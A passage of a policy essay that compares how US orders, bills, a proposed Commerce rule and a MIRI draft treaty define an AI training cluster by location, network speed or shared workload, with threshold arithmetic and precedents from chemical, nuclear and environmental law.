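# Defining an AI training cluster in a treaty: chips in one place, on one network, or running one job

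## What a training cluster is, and why a treaty needs its boundary

An AI training cluster is a group of AI chips that work together to train an AI model. AI chips are processors for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line, and the largest companies install hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would declare their clusters to one another, admit inspectors to them, or keep them below an agreed size. Any such agreement needs a rule for deciding which chips belong to the same cluster, and "cluster" has no settled meaning that drafters could use.

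### From one chip to several campuses

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. ("16-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. With 8-bit numbers, it works about twice as fast but less precisely.) Drafters convert other chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the speed counts as two.

A node is one server or chassis that holds several chips; a common H100 server holds eight. The next level up is the scale-up domain, a group of chips, often one rack or a few, whose links to one another are much faster than the network between servers. Google Cloud's *Terminology*, a glossary for customers who rent its machines, describes a domain of 18 servers with 72 chips in total. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives a speed of about 600 gigabytes per second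 for the links inside a well-equipped server of A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The single Ethernet line between the two servers in the paper's own experiments carried 12.5 gigabytes per second (100 Gbit/s).

Switches, cables and optics then connect the nodes and domains into a fabric, which in a modern data centre can link many thousands of chips. A building houses one or more fabrics, and a campus is a set of neighbouring buildings whose operator can run fast lines between them. The largest system that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, as of March 2025, was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power draw of about 300 megawatts. According to the same study, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have even trained large models on chips at more than one campus.

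People who work with this hardware apply the word "cluster" at different levels of the hierarchy. Google Cloud uses it for a collection of machines on one high-speed fabric. Pilz and colleagues chose the campus because they needed a unit they could count from public reports. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a cluster "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even when those chips are in many locations, provided that a single entity controls them. They concede that this is an unconventional use of the word. Each definition suits its purpose, but none is meant to settle a dispute between two governments.

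### Why training needs communication

These definitions include the network because of how training works. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that determine its output for a given input. In one training step, a group of chips that holds a copy of the model runs a batch of data through it (the forward pass), then works backwards from the errors to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The resulting list of changes, with one entry per parameter, is called the gradient.

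A large training run keeps many copies of the model and gives each copy different data. If every copy applied only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with many badly trained models instead of one good one. So the nodes combine their gradients at the end of each step, and every copy makes the same change. In inference, where the copies only answer users, each one can work independently of the others.

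Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much more network bandwidth a node needs for training than for inference, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up about 1.34 terabytes, which a node must both send and receive at every training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the node needs about 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second, or roughly 2,000 Gbit/s. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second at two bytes per token. That node needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, or 0.01 Gbit/s, so training needs more than 100,000 times as much bandwidth. When they measured traffic between two real servers, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and inference about 10 kilobytes per second, again a factor of about 100,000.

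The experiment used only four chips, and its models fit on one or two of them. A production model may occupy dozens of chips or a few hundred, and the chips that share one copy exchange a great deal of data during both training and inference. Inference avoids only the traffic *between* copies. Some kinds of training also produce less traffic than usual. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time producing answers, which are then used in a smaller amount of training, and LoRA adjusts only a small fraction of the weights. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, reduces traffic further. Heavy traffic between nodes is therefore a good sign of ordinary large-scale training, but light traffic is weaker evidence that no training is taking place.

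### What a treaty does with a cluster

Proposals for AI treaties focus on computation partly because outsiders can measure it. Erben, Negele and colleagues argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, that the amount of computation used to train a model correlates with its capabilities, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that third parties can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. They add that the correlation has weakened because developers now also gain capability in other ways, such as letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. They still consider training computation the best measure available before a model's release.

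Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed draft so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft would require each state to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and interconnects of the chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also require continuous monitoring of those clusters, and suggests using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared work. Finally, it would forbid any group of chips above that size outside a declared facility, which amounts to a cap on the size of unmonitored clusters.

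Alongside these rules stand limits on the training runs themselves. A run above 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the count of arithmetic steps) needs approval and monitoring, and the draft bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP. The line at 16 chips exists largely to protect these two limits, and simple arithmetic connects them:

computation = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies the same formula for estimating their own training runs. One of its worked examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the run used about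 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

For 16 H100s Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Their result implies a peak of about 1,980 trillion operations per second for each chip, so the calculation runs:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

An owner of 16 unregistered chips could reach the lower limit in about a week. Reaching the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times higher, would take about two years, which the draft describes as "somewhat impractical". Both times double with 16-bit numbers. The choice of 16 chips also reflects what inspectors can hope to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite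 difficult below 100.

The 16-chip threshold can be applied only once someone has decided which chips count as one cluster. Take 160 H100s, which would have cost about $5 million in mid-2025. If they form one cluster, it is ten times the threshold, and its owner must register it and admit inspectors. If they form ten clusters of 16, none exceeds the threshold and none has to be registered. But the formula takes no account of where the chips are. If all 160 worked on one training run at the same utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, instead of the two years that 16 would need. The draft forbids states to split up a cluster to escape registration, but to enforce that clause, an inspector must be able to tell one divided cluster from ten unrelated ones.

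### Two ways to count wrongly

A definition can wrongly count unrelated chips as one cluster. Suppose three firms each keep an eight-chip server in the same rented building. A rule that adds up everything under one roof would treat the 24 chips as a cluster above the threshold, although no firm can use another's machine. The firms would then bear the burden of inspection and expose confidential work needlessly, and inspectors would lose time they could have spent elsewhere. Published figures can lead to the same mistake on a much larger scale. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese sources sometimes report a single total for a "computing zone" that consists of several separate campuses. Baker and colleagues guard against this error by requiring single control, without which any large enough set of chips would qualify.

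The opposite error is to count chips separately when they work together, as with the 160 H100s above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the core weakness of any rule that exempts small data centres from monitoring, because small clusters may become useful in combination for a large run if distributed training methods improve. Outsiders already have trouble identifying such combinations. In their dataset of several hundred systems, Pilz and colleagues marked 20 entries as unclear because the chips might be spread across several campuses, and another 8 as most likely decentralised.

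The second error seems more serious for a treaty meant to prevent certain training runs. A needless registration wastes effort, but the first visit can correct it, whereas an unregistered run may finish before anyone looks. However, a definition can also be too broad. A rule that joined all chips under one government would make a whole country a single cluster, and the size limit would no longer separate large operations from small ones. Lowering the limit would not help much either. With a limit of 8 chips instead of 16, the owner of the 160 H100s would need twenty groups instead of ten, which is more trouble for the owner and creates more sites that inspectors could find. But it would also bring many more small, harmless owners into the register, at the sizes where Scher and colleagues expect the search to be hardest.

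### What chips could do and what they are doing

In the formula, the number of chips and their speed describe the hardware's capacity, while utilisation and time describe how much of that capacity was used. A treaty can limit either capacity or use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that drafters can specify a limit as processing speed, in FLOP per second, or as total computation, in FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits both, with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for capacity and thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for use.

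Substituting a limit on capacity for a limit on total computation, or the reverse, requires an assumption about time. Sixteen chips will eventually pass any total, so a capacity limit works only because most violators would not wait two years. A total also does not show the size of the machine used. The 370,000 chip-hours in the Commission's example could be 1,000 chips running for about two weeks or 16 chips running for more than two and a half years.

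Capacity is easier for an inspector to check than use. An inspector who counts chips one day can expect to find them in the same racks the next. Their use can change within minutes, whenever the scheduler (the software that assigns work to chips) starts a new job, and the racks look the same before and after. But capacity can be ambiguous. Some large installations have networks too slow for efficient training, and Pilz and colleagues counted them anyway because an owner can replace the network for roughly 10 to 20% of the system's total cost. A treaty therefore has to specify whether capacity means what the chips could do with their current network or after an upgrade.

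Drafters can choose from three tests. The place test counts chips as one cluster if they stand in one location, such as a building or a campus. The network test counts them as one if they share a network that can pass data between nodes above a stated rate. The workload test counts them as one if they jointly run one workload, wherever they are. The first two tests concern capacity, and the third concerns use. A hall full of idle chips on a fast network is therefore a cluster under the first two tests but not the third. The workload test would also treat two distant campuses training one model over a slow connection as a single cluster, while the other tests would treat them as two.

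## How existing laws and draft treaties word the definition

Definitions built from these tests appear in a 2023 US executive order, a 2024 California bill, a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed later in 2024, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. None of the four is in force. They differ on which tests to use, whether a cluster must pass all of them or only one, and how large it must be.

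### Executive Order 14110: one data centre and one network

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it appeared in the government's official journal, the Federal Register, as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report it to the Commerce Department, with its location and total computing power. Section 4.2(b) set three conditions for such a cluster:

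- Its machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- They have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

A set of machines had to meet all three conditions. Two machines are "transitively" connected if a chain of fast links leads from one to the other, even if no cable joins them directly. Each server in a large hall has cables to only a few switches, so without the word "transitively" an owner could have argued that the hall held thousands of tiny clusters.

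The order's definition combined the place test and the network test with a capacity condition based on peak speed. It had no workload test, so what the machines were doing did not affect whether they met the definition.

The order makes the building part of its definition, but some other definitions do not. Baker and colleagues' glossary defines a compute cluster as an interconnected collection of AI servers, and a data centre as the facility that hosts such clusters. One data centre can then hold several clusters, and a cluster's location is not part of its definition. Under the order, an operator with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres had no cluster to report, because each site reaches about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is below the threshold. Connecting the two sites with a fast cable would not have changed this.

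The order partly made up for this gap by requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were. But for foreign customers of American cloud companies, the planned reporting rules covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations *and* the customer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions. A run of the same size spread over two data centres, neither of which reached 10^20 operations per second alone, would have fallen outside these rules. The location condition therefore weakened the reporting of training runs as well as of hardware.

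The order required the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly. The order's own numbers applied only until the Secretary first set those conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### SB 1047 and the Commerce rule: the location condition disappears

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its drafters copied the order's network condition almost word for word, including the 100 Gbit/s figure, but dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). They changed the capacity from 10^20 to "at least" 10^20, which removed a small uncertainty about whether larger clusters counted. They also required that the machines "can be used" for training AI. The bill used this definition to place duties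 on companies that rent out such clusters.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its own version of the definition on 11 September 2024, in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The proposed rule also omitted the requirement of a single data centre. It raised the link-speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and covered clusters with a capacity greater than 10^20 operations per second. Owners would have had to report every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

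Removing the location condition lets the definition cover several sites at once, while raising the link speed excludes machines on networks between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. The notice does not explain either change. It calls the figures "proposed updated collection parameters", invites comments on them, and says in general terms that the department will keep its conditions in line with technology. SB 1047 also gives no reason for dropping the location condition. A plausible reason, though only an inference, is that large developers had begun to train on more than one campus.

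The location condition may also not have disappeared completely. SB 1047 and the operative text of the proposed rule both use the term "data center networking" without defining it. The term could mean any network as fast as those in data centres, which would include a fast long-distance line between two campuses. It could also mean only the network inside a data centre, in which case the two campuses would remain separate clusters. An owner with two large campuses would have had good reason to prefer this narrower reading. The notice is inconsistent, because its request for comments refers only to "networking" above 300 Gbit/s. A treaty that uses the phrase should state whether lines between sites count.

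The proposed rule and the draft treaty also differ on whose clusters they cover. The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American companies and their foreign branches, so an American-owned cluster abroad could have been reportable. The draft treaty makes each state responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction. This is probably the better approach for a treaty, because inspectors need permission from the state where the chips are. But a cluster that spans a border falls under two jurisdictions, and the draft does not assign it to either.

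The comment period for the Commerce rule ended on 11 October 2024, and the executive order it was meant to carry out was revoked three months later. In February 2026, a website that tracks federal regulations still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) as a proposed rule, with no final version. The 300 Gbit/s definition therefore seems never to have bound anyone.

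### The MIRI draft: any one test is enough

Scher and colleagues published their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. Their unit is the "covered chip cluster", which they define as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet at least one of three conditions:

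- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

These are the place test, the network test and the workload test, joined by "or". Unlike the American texts, the draft also gives examples. These include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (a system with 72 chips), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPUs, "every supercomputer", and three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. The last example mentions no cable between the servers and no common owner, so the three unrelated firms in one rented building would together have a covered cluster.

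The paper gives two requirements for its numbers. Ordinary people should not break the rules by accident, so the bandwidth limit is above that of internet connections outside data centres, and the chip limit is a number that individuals very rarely own. The limits also had to be low enough to prevent dangerous training and to make it hard to distribute a run over many groups below the limit. The paper measures size by computing speed on the grounds that this is the most relevant property of a chip, and that memory also matters for training, but less.

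The draft treaty is stricter than the American texts because its bandwidth threshold is much lower. Two servers joined by a single 100 Gbit/s line do not meet the American order's requirement of "over 100 Gbit/s", but they have four times the bandwidth the draft requires. The draft also requires bandwidths to be added together, whereas the American texts do not specify whether their figure applies to one link, one machine or the whole network.

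The phrase "any set of AI chips *or* networked cluster" offers two alternatives, but the three conditions explain only the second. Read literally, any 17 H100s in a country are "a set of AI chips" above the limit, even if they are in 17 different towns and have nothing to do with one another. This is clearly not the intended meaning, because Article V lets owners keep smaller stocks outside declared facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. That permission would be pointless if every chip in the country already counted together. But a government in a dispute could rely on the literal reading. Deleting "any set of AI chips or" would remove the problem.

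Article V also has rules against evasion, which the American definitions lack. Besides the ban on splitting up a cluster, it forbids owners to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. These rules depend on purpose or on earlier conditions, so an inspector needs records of where the chips were before to apply them. To apply the definition itself, the inspector needs only the facts on the day of the visit.

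### The memory amendment of April 2026

In April 2026 MIRI changed the definition, as announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster is now covered if either its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached directly to the chips, and it holds a model's parameters while the chips run. An H100 has 80 GB, so the new memory limit is 1,280 GB. MIRI made the change because small unregistered groups of chips might train a model together over ordinary internet links.

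The text of the workload condition already covered such groups, because they would be networked to perform a workload together. The amendment therefore adds little to what the treaty forbids, but it changes what an inspector can establish by looking at the hardware. A chip's memory is a published specification, while its part in a distant training run may be very hard to prove.

For H100s, the same number of chips reaches both limits. Chips with more memory relative to their speed reach the memory limit first. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. Two eight-chip H200 servers in one office have exactly 16 H100-equivalents of speed, which does not exceed the old limit, but their 2,256 GB of memory exceeds the new one, so their owner would now have to register them. Memory per chip has tended to grow from one generation to the next, so the memory limit may eventually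 decide most borderline cases.

The new wording also gives the memory limit in the wrong unit. It refers to capacity "or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", but the draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of operations per second. The figure of 1,280 GB in the last sentence of the definition shows what limit was intended. A treaty would be clearer if it stated the two limits separately, each in its own unit. Drafters should also check which version they are quoting, because a parallel treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still lacked the memory limit in June 2026.

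### What "and" and "or" do to coverage

The four texts set such different size limits that the effect of these two words is hard to see. This comparison therefore assumes that every text uses the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and applies it to three servers with eight H100s each. "Fast" means above the bandwidth that each text requires, and "slow" means below it.

| Arrangement of the three servers | Place **and** network (executive order) | Network alone (SB 1047, Commerce rule) | Place **or** network **or** workload (MIRI draft) |
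|---|---|---|---|
| One building, fast network | Cluster | Cluster | Cluster |
| One building, no connection | No cluster | No cluster | Cluster |
| Three buildings, fast network | No cluster | Cluster, if the lines count as "data center networking" | Cluster |
| Three buildings, slow links, one shared job | No cluster | No cluster | Cluster |
| Three buildings, slow links, unrelated jobs | No cluster | No cluster | No cluster |

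Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow the definition, and adding one with "or" can only widen it. The choice also affects what each side has to prove. If the conditions are joined with "and", an inspector has to establish all of them, and the definition doesn't cover the owner's chips if any one fails. If they are joined with "or", the inspector has to establish only one, while the owner has to show that none applies. An inspector who cannot find out what the chips in a locked hall are computing could then still count them and show that they are in the same building.

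With "or", the three unconnected servers in the second row count as a cluster, although they could not train anything together as they stand. The narrower wording was a reasonable choice for the executive order, which placed a reporting duty on the largest companies, because missing a cluster meant the government lacked a piece of information. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the Commerce rule, it said the purpose was to gather information on whether AI systems were safe, reliable and secure against attack and misuse. Missing a cluster would do more harm under a treaty, so "or" seems the better starting point. Drafters can then reduce needless registrations by adding an exception, for example for unconnected servers with different owners.

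The higher the size limit, the more a definition depends on its network and workload tests. With a limit of 16 chips, the place test alone covers almost every important installation, since even a modest data centre has more than 16 chips. The other two tests then matter only for groups of chips that are small at each site. With a limit of 10^20 operations per second, a company could have several very large data centres that each stay below the limit, and the place test would cover none of them. The executive order set a very high limit and also required the chips to be in one place, which made it especially easy for a multi-site cluster to fall outside the definition.

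### How far apart the size limits are

At 16-bit precision an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so the American limit corresponds to

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

The American limit was about 6,300 times the limit of 16 in the MIRI draft. At about $31,000 per chip, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, a cluster at the American limit would have cost about $3.2 billion.

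*How to Catch a GPU*, a survey from July 2026, compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only three state a limit in processing speed. These are the draft by Scher and colleagues and the two proposals that the survey lists as Miotti and Aguirre, each of which sets one limit for regulation and a higher one for prohibition.

| Text | Limit | H100s at 16-bit precision | Consequence above the limit |
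|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and Commerce rule | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | Report to the government |
| Aguirre, upper limit | 10^20 | 101,000 | Prohibition |
| Miotti, upper limit | 10^19 | 10,100 | Prohibition |
| Aguirre, lower limit | 10^18 | 1,010 | Licence or monitoring |
| Miotti, lower limit | 10^17 | 101 | Licence or monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Declared facility, registration and monitoring |

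Aguirre would prohibit clusters at the same computing speed at which the US government only wanted them reported. The texts count operations differently, so the numbers in a table of these thresholds are not comparable.

The executive order and SB 1047 refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so 50,500 of them are enough to reach 10^20 operations per second. Manufacturers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", a method by which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. This doubles the advertised speed again and lowers the number of H100s needed to about 25,000. The basic step in AI calculations is a multiplication followed by an addition, and someone who counted this pair as one operation instead of two could claim that the limit was about 202,000 H100s at 16 bits. The wording allows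 readings that differ by a factor of eight, although the phrase "for training AI" gives some ground for excluding sparsity, which developers seldom use in training.

The Commerce rule settled two of these points by specifying speeds "without sparsity" and requiring, in a note, that a multiplication and addition count as two operations. It did not specify the precision, so a chip's measured speed could still vary by a factor of two, or more for newer chips that can calculate with 4-bit numbers.

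Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. They measure a chip's total processing performance (TPP), with a formula that also appears in American export controls:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, without sparsity) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step counts as two operations. For an H100, it gives 990 × 16 = 15,840 with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 with 8-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,440 at either precision, so the owner cannot fit more chips under the limit by choosing a different number format.

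For training runs, the draft uses a different rule, counting either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^22 8-bit operations counts in full, although its 16-bit equivalent is only half as much. Precision therefore doesn't affect whether a set of chips is a cluster, but it does affect how soon those chips reach a limit on training. This seems right for a cautious treaty, since 8-bit training finishes a run in less time. However, it gives "operations" different meanings in two articles of the same agreement.

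Much of the gap between the cluster limits of 101,000 chips and 16 comes from the size of the training runs they were meant to cover, since the thresholds for runs differ by a factor of 10,000. The American texts paired their cluster limit with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a single run. A cluster exactly at the limit, working at half its peak speed, would reach that threshold in about 23 days. The draft treaty's figure is 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s would reach in a week. Both pairs of numbers fit the aim of watching any cluster that could complete a notable run within weeks.

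Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued, they argue, the size at which clusters need monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. A limit of 101,000 H100s would fall to 16 in about eight years, and a limit of 16 would fall below two chips in two years. This is one of their reasons for restricting research on algorithms as well as hardware.

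The paper also considers introducing the limit in stages. In its example, states would bring data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within the first 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. The first threshold is almost exactly the American limit of 2023. Inspectors could start with the sites easiest to find, but the paper warns that a slower schedule would also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

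## Counting chips in one place

A data centre takes up land, draws power and gives off heat. These physical signs are why a staged treaty would begin with the largest sites, and they are also the basis of the place test. Drafters who use this test have to decide where the boundary runs, whether everything inside it must be under the same control, and what happens when the owner adds a building.

### Where the boundary runs

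The chip count depends heavily on where the treaty draws the boundary of a place. For example, a hypothetical campus has four buildings, each with two halls of 20,000 H100s. Buildings 1 and 2 share a fence, building 3 is across a public road, and building 4 is two kilometres away. One company controls every hall except one in building 2, which belongs to a competitor.

| Boundary | Number of clusters | Largest cluster, all owners | Largest cluster, one owner |
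|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 8 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Building | 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Fenced site | 3 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Neighbouring sites, ignoring public roads | 2 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Everything within 3 km | 1 | 160,000 | 140,000 |

Under the American limit of about 101,000 H100s, the first three boundaries produce no reportable cluster. If drafters ignore the road, including the competitor's hall brings the cluster to 120,000 chips, while excluding it keeps the company just below the limit. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16, every hall is a covered cluster on its own, and the boundary affects only the number of entries in the register.

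Owners can change small units most easily. A partition wall turns one room into two. Dividing a building takes more work, but drafters would still have to say whether two halls joined by a corridor are one building or two. A fence is easy to find on a map, but an owner can put one up in days, so a treaty that relied on fences would mostly lead owners to build more of them.

American environmental law has dealt with similar problems for decades, because many of its rules apply only to a "facility" or "source" above a certain size. A help page on the federal rule for reporting greenhouse gases, *Can you please describe what constitutes a facility?*, quotes a definition that covers properties in physical contact or "separated solely by a public roadway or other public right-of-way". A hospital with four buildings is therefore one facility if its properties are contiguous or adjacent and under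 common ownership or control. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Single Source Determination Guidance* (2017) treats properties separated by a river or a railway the same way. A treaty could adopt this wording almost unchanged, and building 3 would then be counted together with buildings 1 and 2.

An AI treaty should leave out the greenhouse gas rule's exception for military installations. According to *What is the definition of a "facility"?*, another page on the rule, operators of these installations may divide them into several facilities by "distinct and independent functional groupings". A defence ministry could use such a clause to count one large campus as a dozen small facilities.

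A stated distance avoids arguments about fences and roads, but it needs a point to measure from. The Illinois General Assembly publishes a rule for oil and gas sites that uses a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) between the centres of the equipment, and requires that the sites share equipment. Measuring between centres works for a wellhead, but two data centres that are each 400 metres long and built end to end already have their centres 400 metres apart.

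Chains of sites are also difficult to count. Suppose five data centres stand in a row, each a quarter of a mile from the next. Each neighbouring pair is close enough to count together, but the two at the ends are a mile apart. LDEQ's *Contiguous or Adjacent Properties in the Oil and Natural Gas Sector*, guidance from Louisiana's environment department, advises against letting sites be "daisy chained" in this way. Chaining made sense in the executive order's network condition because data can pass along a chain of cables, but being near the same neighbour doesn't connect two sites. If a treaty allowed chaining, a district full of data centres could count as one cluster. If it forbade chaining without saying how to group the sites, it would be unclear which neighbours to count the middle building with.

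A treaty could solve both problems by defining chips as in one place if they all fit inside a circle of a stated diameter. An inspector would move the circle across the map to find the position that contains the most chips. The diameter is still arbitrary, but two governments with the same map would get the same count.

### Whose chips count, and from when

If chips were counted together only when they had the same owner, an owner could avoid a combined count by putting each building in a separate company. Environmental law uses control rather than ownership for this reason, and the US Environmental Protection Agency adds up polluting activities only if they are under the control of "the same person (or persons under common control)". Control is harder to establish in a data centre than in a refinery, since one firm may own the hall, another may own the chips, and a third may rent them. It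 seems safer to count everything inside the boundary first and let owners apply for separate treatment if they can show that they are independent. The owner then has to produce the contracts and company records, which an inspector would struggle to obtain.

Disputes of this kind have already arisen over data centres, though so far they concern the power plants. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a law firm's note, says that treating a data centre and its on-site power plant as one source can determine whether their combined emissions exceed a major threshold. *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, discusses a planned plant of about 500 megawatts that would serve only the neighbouring data centre, which a different company owns. Earthjustice argues that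 the plant would meet the EPA's own test for a "support facility" of the data centre.

For buildings added later, the treaty must say whether chips count from the day the owner plans them, installs them or switches them on. The MIRI draft's 90-day updates are too slow to catch the earlier example of 160 H100s, which could complete a banned run in 73 days. An owner who installed them just after one update could finish before the next was due. Requiring advance notice would close this gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to notify the OPCW, the organisation that carries it out, at least 180 days before planned changes to their facilities for the most dangerous chemicals.

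Owners may also try to shrink a site they have already declared. The US EPA faced the same problem, and in a 1998 letter it took the position that activities long counted as one source should not become two because someone had reconsidered whether the properties were adjacent. A treaty could require that a declared cluster remain one cluster until inspectors have seen the chips leave.

### The chemical and nuclear precedents

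The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* does not choose between small and large boundaries. It defines three levels, one inside another:

- A "unit" is the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A "plant" is "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" with one or more units.
- A "plant site" is "the local integration of one or more plants" that are "under one operational control", including shared offices, workshops and utilities.

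A similar structure for AI would distinguish a group of connected racks, a building and a campus. One advantage of several levels is that each can carry different duties. The convention divides dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. For Schedule 2, the amount of a chemical that a single plant produces, processes or consumes decides whether the state has to declare the whole plant site, and the declaration must give the location of each relevant plant, down to the building number. The thresholds for routine inspection are ten times higher. For most chemicals in part A of the schedule, for example, declaration begins above 100 kg a year and inspection above 1 tonne.

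Schedule 3 shows why it matters whether a limit applies to each plant or to the whole site. A state must declare a site if at least one plant there produces more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical a year, and the site is open to inspection if such plants together produce more than 200 tonnes. Seven plants producing 31 tonnes each would exceed both thresholds. If the 30 tonnes apply to each plant separately, as the wording suggests, ten plants producing 25 tonnes each would exceed neither, although together they produce more. A limit per building would likewise let an AI campus avoid the rules by spreading its chips across buildings. A treaty should therefore apply its limits to the total number of chips on the campus, although it could still follow the convention in requiring declarations at one size and routine inspections at ten times that size.

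The annex also allows for disagreement about the boundary. A state that requests a challenge inspection specifies a "requested perimeter" by coordinates or on a map. The inspected state may propose an "alternative perimeter", and the two sides negotiate a "final perimeter". An AI treaty will need a similar procedure, since the inspected state may say that a disputed building belongs to a neighbour.

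The comparison fails in several ways. Chemical thresholds measure what a plant made or used in a year, so they limit use, whereas the place test measures capacity. Chemical inspectors can also take samples to check for undeclared substances, but computation leaves no residue on a chip. The convention gives a state at least 48 hours' notice before a Schedule 2 inspection. An operator could hardly remove a chemical reactor in that time, but could take away many servers by lorry.

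Nuclear inspectors use the term "site", and the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Model Additional Protocol largely lets the inspected state set a site's boundaries. A site is the area that the state marks out in its design information for a nuclear facility, together with installations in the same place that provide or use essential services. The state must then account for everything inside. Slovenia's agreement with the IAEA calls for "a general description of each building on each site, including its use", its contents where these are not apparent, and a map. Such a requirement would be valuable in an AI treaty, because a warehouse beside a data hall may hold many chips that nobody has plugged in yet.

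Letting the owner draw the boundary works less well for chips than for nuclear facilities. A nuclear facility has a reason to keep its waste treatment and heavily shielded workshops nearby, and the clause on essential services includes them in the site even if the state would prefer to leave them out. A data hall needs power and cooling, but each building can have its own, so a state could mark out every building on a campus as a separate site without separating any of them from its essential services.

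### Whether a connection can make distant sites "adjacent"

Drafters who worry about campuses that work together may want to define a place broadly enough to include them. The EPA tried this for many years. Its test for air permits counts polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, are under common control and are located on "contiguous or adjacent" properties. Contiguous properties touch each other. To decide whether other properties were adjacent, the agency considered both how close they were and whether they worked as a unit. In 1981 it treated two General Motors operations a mile apart as adjacent because a dedicated railway joined them. Later it told officials in Colorado that a mine and a plant 35 to 40 miles apart could be one source because a pipeline connected them. But it separated two gas terminals only 0.9 miles apart because their operations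 were unrelated.

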